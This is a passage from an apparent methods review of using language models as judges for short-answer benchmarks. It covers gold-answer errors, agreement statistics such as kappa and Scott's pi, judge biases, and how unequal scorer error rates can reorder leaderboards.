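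Evasive responses cause the same trouble. SimpleQA Verified counts "I cannot find any information" as not attempted. The rule added in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* marks a response incorrect if it claims that the person or event in the question doesn't exist. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark, goes further and marks a response incorrect if it invents an excuse for not knowing, such as a lack of clear records. When its makers added examples of such excuses and of garbled text to the prompt, the judge's agreement with experts about "incorrect" versus "not attempted" rose from 75.27% to 97.58% on one model's outputs. Some apparent errors of judgment evidently come from vague prompts.

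### Why grading should be easier than answering

The usual argument for letting a model grade questions it might not be able to answer is that, with a gold answer, it only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing in the context of the question. Without one, it would need to know the subject well enough to tell whether the response is one of the possible correct answers. Someone who has never heard of *Nighthawks* can still see that "The painter was Edward Hopper" agrees with "Edward Hopper".

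The argument depends on three premises:

1. The gold answer is correct and complete.
2. The judge can tell from the text whether the two answers are equivalent.
3. The judge follows the gold answer even when it believes something else.

Gold answers contain errors, even in carefully built benchmarks, and a judge that follows a wrong gold answer gives the wrong verdict. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and the judge marked 56 answers incorrect. Checking these by hand, they found that 15 were the judge's mistakes, 13 were the third person's, and 28 came from faults in the benchmark, so they put its error rate at about 3%. One question asks when an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the car was there in both 2014 and 2015. Other benchmarks may have much higher error rates. A July 2025 review by Skarlinski and colleagues, cited in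 the *Humanity's Last Exam* paper, concluded that about 30% of that benchmark's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

It also isn't always clear from the text whether two answers are equivalent. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a task that asks for a graph (a network of points and links) containing a cycle. Deciding whether two large graphs have the same structure can be hard, while finding a cycle is easy. Comparing a response with the gold answer is therefore harder than checking it for a cycle, and would wrongly reject every other graph that has one. Numerical answers pose a milder version of the problem. Asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour, one model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. The gold answer is 200, and the judge can't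 tell from either text whether 180 is close enough. SimpleQA Verified solves this by including the acceptable range in the gold answer.

The last premise, that the judge relies only on the reference answer, is the hardest to check. Prompts tell the judge to compare the answers and do nothing else, but it may still accept a response because it matches what the model learned in training. If the reference answer is wrong, a judge that ignores it may grade the response correctly. The score would then be closer to the truth on that item, but nobody could tell from the benchmark's documentation which items were graded this way.

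So the argument is strong for short, unique, well-checked answers, and it weakens quickly as questions move away from that.

### How closely judges follow human graders

Chandak and colleagues tested the argument directly by comparing judges that had the gold answer, a method they call "answer matching", with judges that did not. They used Scott's π to measure agreement, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

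On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, they graded Qwen2.5-7B's responses in several ways and compared the verdicts with Math-Verify's. They also gave the model multiple-choice versions of the same problems:

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Judge with gold answer, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Judge with gold answer, Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| Judge without gold answer, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.72 |
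| Multiple choice, each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice, all options shown | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, most probable option | 0.07 |

A small model with the gold answer did far better than a model about 400 times its size without it. The gap between DeepSeek-V3's results with and without the gold answer also suggests that it followed the reference rather than relying mostly on its own opinion. But these results don't show what it would do with a false gold answer, and the judges were scored against a program that sometimes rejects equivalent answers.

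Judging each option separately had a π of only 0.43, though it put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. The two methods credited the model for different problems. With all the options visible, 85% of the errors were false positives, because a model can pick the right option without being able to produce the answer. To show how far such shortcuts can go, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose among the options of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, without seeing the questions. It scored 41%, compared with 10% for guessing.

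Most answers in MMLU-Pro and in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, are in words, so the researchers graded responses from four models by hand. They used web searches and calculators and spent more than a minute on each response. Their results cover 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond that two annotators considered specific enough to have a single answer.

On both sets, recent judge models given the gold answer agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. Even the small Qwen3-4B came close to that level. Judges without the gold answer matched the human grader less well, and multiple-choice scoring was worse still. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged without the gold answer, more than 80% of their errors were false positives.

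These results favour judging with a reference partly because of how the study was designed. The human graders also compared each response with the gold answer, so a false gold answer would mislead both them and the judge, and count as agreement. The filter also removed more than half of the questions, mainly those that make no sense without their answer options or that have several good answers. The findings support replacing string matching with a judge on questions like SimpleQA's, but they don't extend to questions with many valid answers.

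Rankings changed when Chandak and colleagues switched from multiple-choice questions to free responses graded by a judge. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably in the rankings on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. Several of OpenAI's smaller chat models rose. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20%, and the best model reached only about 60%. The prompt changed along with the scoring method, so these differences aren't purely an effect of grading. The rankings stayed highly stable when DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B each judged the same responses. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could game the judge, for instance with deliberately vague answers.

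Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion on reading-comprehension questions in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, a revised account of the 1,288 labelled answers described earlier. The average correlation with human judgment was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1, slightly higher than in the first version. Lowering the F1 cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 raised its correlation only to 0.45. The three judges averaged 0.65 (Mistral 7B), 0.75 (Llama 3.3 70B) and 0.85 (Qwen 2.5 72B).

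The best judge's reliability varied across the models it graded. Its correlation with the human labels was 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B's answers but only 0.72 for Mixtral 8x7B's. It handled numbers well and job titles less well. Rewording the prompt made little difference, and judges often did best without worked examples or the source passage.

Ho and colleagues drew 200 questions for this check and dropped 39 because the gold answer was wrong. Their correlations therefore describe how judges perform when the gold answer is right, which was true of only about four in five of the sampled questions. A single annotator labelled each answer, so agreement between annotators is unknown.

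### Changing the judge

Ho and colleagues' own scores show that the judge's identity can matter a great deal. On Quoref, a benchmark about tracking who or what a passage refers to, the judges graded the same answers from two small models as follows:

| Judge | Mistral 7B's answers | Qwen 2 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65.6% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 64.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.9% | 61.1% |

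Mistral 7B is 16 points ahead under one judge and behind under the other two. All three judges are old, but newer judges aren't necessarily interchangeable with the best ones. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 models with human annotators. Only 36 reached a correlation of 0.80, and 27 of those also reached the top tier on chance-corrected agreement.

Two studies from October 2026 found much smaller effects with current judges. Aji and colleagues took 3,384 stored responses to *HyperBrowseComp*, from eight combinations of model and search tool on the same 423 questions. The models had graded their own answers, and three fixed judges then graded them again:

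| Judge | Accuracy | Change (points) | Correct to incorrect | Incorrect to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model itself | 21.37% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21.87% | +0.50 | 3 | 20 |
| GLM-4.7 | 20.86% | −0.50 | 28 | 11 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 20.57% | −0.80 | 34 | 7 |

Each new judge agreed with the original verdict at least 98.7% of the time, but almost four-fifths of the responses were wrong, and obviously wrong answers are easy to grade. Kimi K2 Thinking overturned 34 of the 723 "correct" verdicts, or nearly 5%. Gemini 3.7 Flash was also one of the models under test, so some of the responses it judged were its own. Aji and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's rankings are robust to the choice of judge, but because their comparison pools all eight combinations, it can't show whether two close competitors would swap places.

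Turali, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) did compare systems separately in *PANINI-DR*, which presents a multi-agent research system. They used 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. They graded each answer by the majority of three verdicts from GPT-5.6 Luna, then did the same with GPT-5.6 Terra. Switching from Luna to Terra changed one of the 750 majority verdicts, which raised PANINI-DR from 110 correct answers to 111, or 0.7 percentage points, and didn't change the order of the five systems.

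Questions like these suit a judge unusually well because each was written to have one short answer that is easy to check. For such questions, the choice among strong current judges probably matters less than the wording of the instructions or the quality of the gold answers. However, neither comparison used human labels, so neither would reveal an error that all the judges share. Such an error is most likely in *PANINI-DR*, where both judges are OpenAI models from the same family.

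## Errors judges make, and how agreement with people is measured

Comparing judges' verdicts with human labels has revealed several kinds of error on ordinary answers, where nobody was trying to fool the judge.

### Long answers

When asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, InstructGPT named Jack Nicholson and added convincing detail, but Nicholson won in 1976. Kamalloo and colleagues examined the 86 questions that InstructGPT got wrong without examples in its prompt and found that 47 of the answers made unsupported claims. They then gave two models the gold answers and had them judge InstructGPT's answers. InstructGPT accepted 30 of the 47 as correct, and GPT-4 accepted 9.

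Accepting those 30 answers should have raised InstructGPT's score by 10 points, but the InstructGPT judge scored it at 77.1%, only 5.7 points above the human score. The judge must therefore also have rejected at least 13 correct answers. GPT-4 rejected far more of the unsupported answers but accepted only slightly more of the correct ones. Of the 493 correct answers that exact match had missed across all twelve systems, InstructGPT rejected 149 and GPT-4 rejected 137.

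Long answers can also make a judge too strict. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge the responses in EVOUNA, their set of human-labelled answers, and had a second person label a sample of them. These are the results on Natural Questions:

| System | Judge agrees with human label | Second person agrees | Score from judge | Score from human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR + FiD | 93.6% | 96.3% | 67.3% | 68.9% |
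| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 96.8% | 58.8% | 65.5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 82.2% | 95.6% | 63.0% | 73.0% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 80.9% | 96.6% | 66.2% | 78.8% |
| Bing Chat | 69.5% | 95.5% | 54.1% | 79.9% |

The judge was accurate on DPR + FiD's short answers and much less accurate on Bing Chat's long ones. It ranked Bing Chat last, while the annotators ranked it first. The figures imply that the judge rejected correct answers from Bing Chat about twelve times as often as it accepted wrong ones. The two ChatGPT models also gave long answers, and the judge was right on more than 80% of those, so length can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues suspect that Bing Chat's unusual formatting and extra information also contributed.

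The judge's accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. Asking the judge to give reasons lowered its accuracy on Bing Chat's answers to 55.6%, while asking it to think step by step raised it to 80.4%. But step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on the short answers from DPR + FiD.

Newer judges seldom accept wrong answers of this kind. For *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) drew 998 answers from EVOUNA and had people check the facts in 400 of them. A yes-or-no judge running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accepted about 2.7% of the wrong answers and rejected about 19.8% of the correct ones. Containment matching accepted 5.8% and rejected 28.4%. These figures pool all five systems, so they don't show whether Bing Chat's answers are still the hardest to judge.

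Many of the remaining rejections seem to come from the gold answers. On 624 answers that Feng and colleagues used during development, this kind of judge was too strict on 66 and too lenient on 5. Most of the 66 had an incomplete list of gold answers, and a stronger judge that follows the same list would probably make the same errors.

Judges sometimes disregard the gold answer. One EVOUNA question asks for the first chief minister of West Bengal. The gold answer is Prafulla Chandra Ghosh, but the GPT-3.5 judge accepted "Dr. Bidhan Chandra Roy". Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge may have relied on its own knowledge.

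### Working, lists and numbers

A judge that reads a full solution may give credit for good working that ends in a wrong result. *StudyBench* (2026), a test of physics and astronomy problems, shows its judge the whole solution, so its prompt tells the judge to mark a correct derivation with a wrong final value as incorrect. The grader in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) follows a similar rule but sees only the selected answer, which removes most of the risk.

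It is unclear how often judges make this mistake on short-answer benchmarks. The closest evidence comes from proofs, where partial credit is legitimate. According to *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader without a reference solution or marking scheme gave higher marks than one with both in over 60% of cases. But graders can also be too harsh. One solution to a 2022 Putnam competition problem handled several cases correctly but ended with a wrong expression, and the automated grader penalised that error twice.

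Judges also make errors that a simple program would avoid. The grader in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* accepted 3 of 100 blank answers, its only mistakes in a test on constructed cases. A line of code that marks blanks incorrect prevents this error. Another grader, described in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), accepted a student's explanation of why topaz was the hardest mineral in an experiment. After the researchers replaced some words with synonyms, it rejected the answer for supposedly naming quartz, a word that appears nowhere in the text.

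Judges wrongly reject some answers that contain lists and wrongly accept others. *ReCoQA* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of questions about Chinese real estate and used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as a judge. The judge rejected a response that named the right three housing communities in Hangzhou but in reverse order. Another question asked how many shopping centres lie within two kilometres of a housing complex in Shenzhen. The gold answer was 18, but the judge accepted a response that listed shopping centres by name and never gave a number.

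The judge can't always ignore order, because some questions in the same benchmark ask for the distances to three named places, and listing the right numbers in the wrong order makes the answer wrong. The judge has to determine from each question whether order matters.

Despite these mistakes, the judge's totals were almost identical to those from exact match:

| Model | Exact match | Judge | Difference (points) |
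|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.89% | 69.92% | +0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.07% | 66.84% | −0.23 |
| Qwen3-30B A3B | 82.60% | 82.29% | −0.31 |
| GLM4.5-Air | 73.36% | 73.09% | −0.27 |

The difference between two totals is the number of answers that only the judge accepts minus the number that only exact match accepts. *ReCoQA*'s test set has about 2,900 questions, so a difference of 0.03 points is one answer. If the judge wrongly accepted 60 lists and wrongly rejected 59 reordered ones, its total would rise by one answer even though 119 verdicts were wrong. One wrong acceptance would produce the same difference, so the number of wrong verdicts can't be worked out from the totals.

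Zhang and colleagues conclude that exact match is the most reliable measure for their benchmark. That is reasonable for names and numbers from a database, although clearer instructions might have fixed both of the judge's faults. The near-equal totals also would not reliably predict how the judge would score another model. A model that often listed names instead of counting them would gain from the judge's leniency, with nothing to offset the gain.

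It can be hard to say whether a judge has made an error on a numerical answer. *StudyBench* tells its judge to allow "reasonable rounding" but doesn't define it. If the gold answer is 3.97, the judge could accept or reject 3.99 and be following its instructions either way. People can be just as lenient, and the annotators in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues treated "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees" as equivalent, and also "1524" and "the 16th century". A judge is clearly too lenient on a number only if it accepts an answer outside a tolerance stated by the benchmark, such as the acceptable ranges in SimpleQA Verified.

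### Favouring related models

A judge may favour its own answers or those of models from the same family. Higher scores alone don't prove this, because those answers may actually be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses this problem. One solution is to compare different judges' verdicts on the same answers.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested whether judges favor answers from their own model family by having eight judges each rank eight answers to medical questions. On average, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. For a judge's own answer alone, the difference was 1.22 positions. Because the family average includes the judge's own answer, the study can't isolate a preference for related models.

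Not every judge model favours its own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated that Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than expected, while GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own families.

A reference answer should reduce such preferences, since the judge has something definite to compare each response with, but it may not remove them. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied judges that handle images as well as text, and found that all of them favoured their own outputs both with and without references. The effect is probably smaller when the judge only has to compare two names, but these studies don't measure that case. Self-preference could partly explain why InstructGPT accepted 30 of its own unsupported answers, though GPT-4 may have done better simply because it was a stronger model.

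### Changing verdicts

A judge can give different verdicts on the same input even when its version is fixed and its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, is set to zero. Evaluators often use these settings to make verdicts repeatable. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs with these settings, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge.

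In most of those verdicts, the judge chose the better of two responses. Such choices can be very close. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran a judge on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of user prompts, for two models of similar strength. The outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts, but the total score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points because most changes cancelled out. Switching to a different judge moved the total score by up to four points.

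Verdicts based on a gold answer appear more stable. In the study by Feng and colleagues, two runs of the yes-or-no judge differed on about 1.8% of answers. A different judge model, GPT-6.1 Terra, declined to score 8% to 13% of the answers under the same kinds of prompt, so its scores would rest on fewer items.

A judge can score consistently and still be wrong. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o score each response five times on a scale from 1 to 5. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random scores. Removing both the reference answer and the scoring criteria from the prompt lowered alpha only from 0.908 to 0.896, but it lowered the correlation with human scores from 0.666 to 0.487. Rerunning the judge to check its consistency would therefore have revealed very little of the decline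 in agreement with people.

### Why raw agreement flatters a judge

The simplest way to compare a judge with people is to count how often their verdicts match. This measure can make a useless judge look good. If a model answers 90% of questions wrongly, a judge that marks everything incorrect agrees with the human labels 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

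κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the person each kept their own share of "correct" verdicts but assigned them independently of each other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge that marks everything incorrect has p_o = p_e = 0.9, so its kappa is 0. Scott's π, which Chandak and colleagues used, differs only in how it estimates chance agreement.

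*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, provides real figures for an example. Its authors compared a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with human labels:

| | Person: correct | Person: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

1. The observed agreement is 0.612 + 0.271 = 0.883.
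2. By chance, both would say "correct" on 0.621 × 0.720 = 0.447 of the answers and "incorrect" on 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.106, so p_e is 0.553.
3. Kappa is (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) = 0.74.

The two human raters reached a kappa of 0.88 with each other, so the judge fell short of a second person.

Kappa doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. This judge accepted 85% of the correct answers and rejected 97% of the wrong ones. Because it was mostly too strict, it scored the model at 62.1% instead of 72.0%, despite an agreement rate of 88%. By contrast, *ReCoQA*'s judge made obvious mistakes but still produced nearly the same totals as exact match.

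Kappa also depends on the share of answers that are correct. If the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, graded a much harder benchmark on which only 5% of answers were correct, its raw agreement would rise to 96% but its kappa would fall to 0.67. Because both figures change with the benchmark, evaluators should publish the full table of verdicts so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

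### Kappa on preference benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with people on MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended conversations. For each of 2,391 pairs of responses, the judge and the human rater each picked the better response or called a tie. Most judges agreed with people on 80% to 85% of the pairs, which the paper equates with a kappa near 0.48. Across all 21 judges, kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51.

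The paper calls the agreement rate "exact match". Here the term means that two verdicts are the same, not that an answer string matches a gold answer.

Chance agreement can explain only part of the gap between the agreement rate and kappa, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. They estimate that chance agreement on MT-Bench is about one third, so an agreement rate of 85% would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from pairs that people called a tie, which the agreement rate leaves out and kappa apparently includes. If so, a kappa of 0.48 implies that the judges agreed with people on only about 65% of all pairs.

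Results on RewardBench support this explanation. Its labels mark one response in each pair as better, so there are no human ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the labels on 95.6% of pairs and had a kappa of 0.90, close to the 0.91 that the formula gives for two equally common verdicts.

MT-Bench measures whether a judge shares people's preferences, so a kappa of 0.48 there doesn't mean judges are equally unreliable when they compare a response with a gold answer. A judge's rank on MT-Bench is also a poor predictor of how well it recognises correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness.

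### When people disagree

People also disagree with one another, and how much depends on what they are asked to do:

| Study | What the annotators judged against | Kappa between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Kamalloo and colleagues, NQ-Open | facts they could look up | 0.73 |
| Feng and colleagues, EVOUNA | facts they looked up | 0.74 |
| Kamalloo and colleagues, CuratedTREC 2002 | facts, on questions screened for ambiguity | 0.84 |
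| Wang and colleagues, Natural Questions | the gold answers | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| *Beyond Case Law* | the gold answer and legal documents | 0.88 |

Annotators agreed more when they had a gold answer or when someone had already removed ambiguous and outdated questions. The studies differ in other ways too, but the pattern makes sense. For example, the answer to "What is the corporate tax rate in Great Britain?" depends on the year, and a gold answer shows annotators which one the benchmark counts as correct.

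Annotators can agree on what a gold answer means even when it is false. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers labeled incorrect in EVOUNA are factually correct. A judge that rejects one of these answers follows the benchmark correctly, but makes an error if the aim is to measure knowledge. Adding annotators doesn't resolve this, because labels for agreement with the gold answer and labels for factual correctness measure different things.

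Human labels can show that a judge is worse than a person if the judge disagrees with them much more often than a second person does under the same instructions. On Bing Chat's answers, the GPT-3.5 judge disagreed with the human label 30.5% of the time, compared with 4.5% for a second person, so ambiguous questions can't account for most of the judge's errors. If two judges each disagree with the labels about as often as a second person does, the labels can't show which judge is better.

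Many studies ask a third annotator to break ties. This gives every answer a label, but a two-to-one vote on an ambiguous question is weak evidence that the judge got it wrong. Feng and colleagues repeated their main tests with every disputed label set to one annotator's view, and then to the other's, and their conclusions held both times.

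## When the scoring rule changes the ranking of models

People often read a leaderboard for the order of the models rather than their exact scores. These readers could ignore a strict scorer's false negatives if it lowered every score by about the same amount. Pall describes this view as treating the errors as "a small, uniform tax on every model that leaves rankings intact". Apart from chance, rankings do stay intact if the scorer makes errors at the same rates for every model, but the worse of two models can come out ahead if the rates differ.

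### The expected score

Let θ be a model's true accuracy. The scorer accepts a share q1 of the model's correct answers and, by mistake, a share 1 − q0 of its wrong ones. The expected score p is therefore:

p = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* does, gives:

p = J × θ + (1 − q0)

Here J is Youden's J, or q1 + q0 − 1. If models A and B share the same error rates, the term 1 − q0 cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

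p_A − p_B = J × (θ_A − θ_B)

If J is above zero, the better model still has the higher expected score, but its lead shrinks to J times its true size. If J is zero, every model has the same expected score, and if J is negative, the order reverses.

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, J is 0.6. Under this judge, a model that is right 80% of the time has an expected score of 78%, and one that is right 50% of the time has an expected score of 60%. The judge lowers the stronger model's score by 2 points and raises the weaker model's by 10, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 18.

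A strict scorer that never accepts a wrong answer has a specificity of 1, and the formula reduces to p = q1 × θ. If the models share the same error rates, each loses the same proportion of its score, so their order doesn't change. Higher-scoring models still lose more points. With a sensitivity of 0.70, the 80% model loses 24 points and the 50% model loses 15.

These are expected scores, which a real benchmark only approximates because it has a limited number of items. Shrinking the gap makes it easier for chance to reverse the order, because the random variation doesn't shrink with it. With J at 0.6, separating the same two models takes roughly 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many items as with a perfect scorer.

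### When the error rates differ

Suppose that model A answers more questions correctly than model B but tends to phrase its answers in ways the scorer rejects. Suppose also that the scorer never accepts a wrong answer.

| | True accuracy | Sensitivity | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 0.70 | 0.70 × 80% = 56.0% |
| Model B | 72% | 0.95 | 0.95 × 72% = 68.4% |

A's true accuracy is 8 points higher than B's, but its measured score is 12.4 points lower. When specificity is 1, B scores higher than A if q1_A × θ_A is less than q1_B × θ_B. B's true accuracy is 90% of A's, so B scores higher whenever the scorer's sensitivity to A's answers is less than 90% of its sensitivity to B's, which here means below 0.855.

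The errors in this example all go in the same direction, but that doesn't make the comparison fair. Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared rules for assigning confidence to a model's answers. Exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. Each wrongly rejected answer favoured whichever rule had assigned it lower confidence, and together these errors changed which rule looked better. Containment matching rejected only 19 of the correct answers but accepted 2 of the wrong ones.

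Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives a formula that covers both kinds of error. A model's signed error, b, is the share of its responses that are false positives minus the share that are false negatives:

b = (1 − q0) × (1 − θ) − (1 − q1) × θ

The reported gap between two models equals the true gap plus b_A − b_B. In the example, b is −24.0 points for A and −3.6 for B. The difference of −20.4 turns A's lead of 8 points into a deficit of 12.4.

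The scorer's overall accuracy can hide a wrong ranking. On equal numbers of responses from A and B, the scorer would agree with the human labels 86.2% of the time but still rank the two models in the wrong order.

The algebra comes from epidemiology, where a medical test with different error rates in two groups distorts the comparison between them. Crayton applied it to prompts instead of models. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, then received a follow-up message. A scorer flagged responses that made unsupported claims, and it agreed with the reference labels 92.4% of the time in a balanced check of 288 responses. But according to the scorer, a message expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral message. According to the reference labels, the increase was only 2.3 points, which could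 be chance. Another language model supplied those labels, so they contain errors too.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that LLM judges reversed the ranking of two real models. On the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen with Mistral Large as the judge, and 11.5 points lower with Gemma 4 31B. The second judge is from the same family as the model it scored too low, so family favouritism can't be the cause.

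Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and Gemma 4 31B had 0.18 and 0.53. These values are much lower than those of recent judges that have a gold answer, so the biology result shows a possible rather than a typical amount of distortion from unequal error rates.

The mathematics questions show that judges can reverse a near-tie. Gemma was only 0.3 points ahead, but the judges put it 4.6 and 3.8 points behind, and the 95% intervals around both gaps excluded zero. This happened even though the difference in each judge's J between the two models was small enough that it could be due to chance.

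### Two rankings of the same responses

Pall used IndiaFinBench, a benchmark on Indian financial regulation released in April 2026, to test the assumption that a stricter scoring rule lowers every model's score equally. The benchmark's 406 items come from 34 documents issued by India's securities regulator and central bank. In 174 items the model has to find a rule or threshold in a passage, in 92 it has to calculate a figure, in 78 it has to work out dates or the order of events, and in 62 it has to decide whether two passages contradict each other. Twelve models answered every item, and Pall scored the same stored responses in two ways.

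The "strict" scorer is more lenient than its name suggests. It accepts a response that passes any of these tests:

1. It equals the gold answer after normalization.
2. Its words are similar enough to the gold answer's, with a score of at least 0.72 on a fuzzy-matching scale.
3. It contains exactly the same set of numbers.
4. On contradiction items, it begins with the right "Yes" or "No".

By this description, "19,000 crore" should pass when the gold answer is "Rs. 19,000 crore", so Pall's opening example fits plain exact match better than this scorer. But an answer that shows its working fails the third test, because the intermediate figures change its set of numbers. The prompts made this more likely, since the calculation items asked for the steps even though the general instructions asked for only the answer.

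The judge was phi4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model unrelated to any of the twelve models. It was instructed to ignore differences in formatting, extra steps and rounding within 1%. For each model, it graded all 344 items outside the contradiction task, including those the strict scorer had accepted. Contradiction items were still scored by yes-or-no match.

| Model | Strict score | Strict rank | Judge score | Judge rank |
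|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.66% | 1 | 89.66% | 9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.47% | 2 | 92.36% | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.74% | 3 | 88.67% | 10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.25% | 4 | 94.33% | 2 |
| Kimi K2 | 81.53% | 5 | 93.35% | 5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.82% | 6 | 87.19% | 11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.08% | 7 | 93.60% | 4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 77.09% | 8 | 93.84% | 3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.85% | 9 | 93.10% | 6 |
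| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.11% | 10 | 94.83% | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.86% | 11 | 91.38% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 75.12% | 12 | 92.36% | 7 |

In Pall's comparison, only Kimi K2 kept its rank when the scoring changed from exact match to a judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 10th to 1st, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 14.5 points to 7.6. A combined score, which accepts an answer if either method does, gives a third order. Two models tie for 7th under the judge, and Pall ranks the next one 8th rather than 9th.

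Spearman's correlation was −0.273, on a scale from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. The p-value was 0.39, meaning unrelated rankings of twelve models would produce a correlation at least this far from zero 39% of the time.

Even if the true order is unknown, the disagreement between the rankings suggests that at least one scorer's error rates differ between models. If each scorer had the same error rates for every model, both would reproduce the true order, apart from chance. The narrower spread under the judge is harder to interpret. The strict scorer may exaggerate differences by penalizing some models' formats, or the judge may hide real differences by accepting too many wrong answers.

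Pall also reports how often the judge overturned the strict scorer's verdicts on each model. Those rates imply these counts:

| Model | Strict failures the judge accepted | Strict passes the judge rejected | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 7 | +76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58 | 38 | +20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28 | 28 | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same total under both methods, even though they disagreed on 56 of its answers. It fell from 1st to 9th because most of the other models gained. Llama 3.3 70B gained almost 5 points but dropped seven ranks. Much of its fall came from the 38 exact-match passes that the judge rejected, so its new rank depends partly on whether those rejections were right.

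### How much of the reshuffle to believe

With only twelve models, the correlation is very imprecise. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 0.4, so the rankings could be anywhere from strongly reversed to weakly in agreement, but they are unlikely to be nearly identical.

Many of the models are also too close to rank reliably. Under the judge, the top nine are within 3.5 points of each other, or 14 items. Under the strict scorer, only 29 of the 66 pairs of models differ significantly once the test accounts for items drawn from the same document. All twelve models got the same result on 148 items under the strict scorer, so those items don't help rank them.

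The judge, phi4-mini, was unreliable where the choice of judge mattered. Pall read 174 answers on which it disagreed with another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and sided with phi4-mini on only 43.1% of them. Two volunteers who didn't know either judge's verdicts read 62 of the same answers and split almost evenly. Because these were all disputed answers, the results don't measure phi4-mini's overall accuracy.

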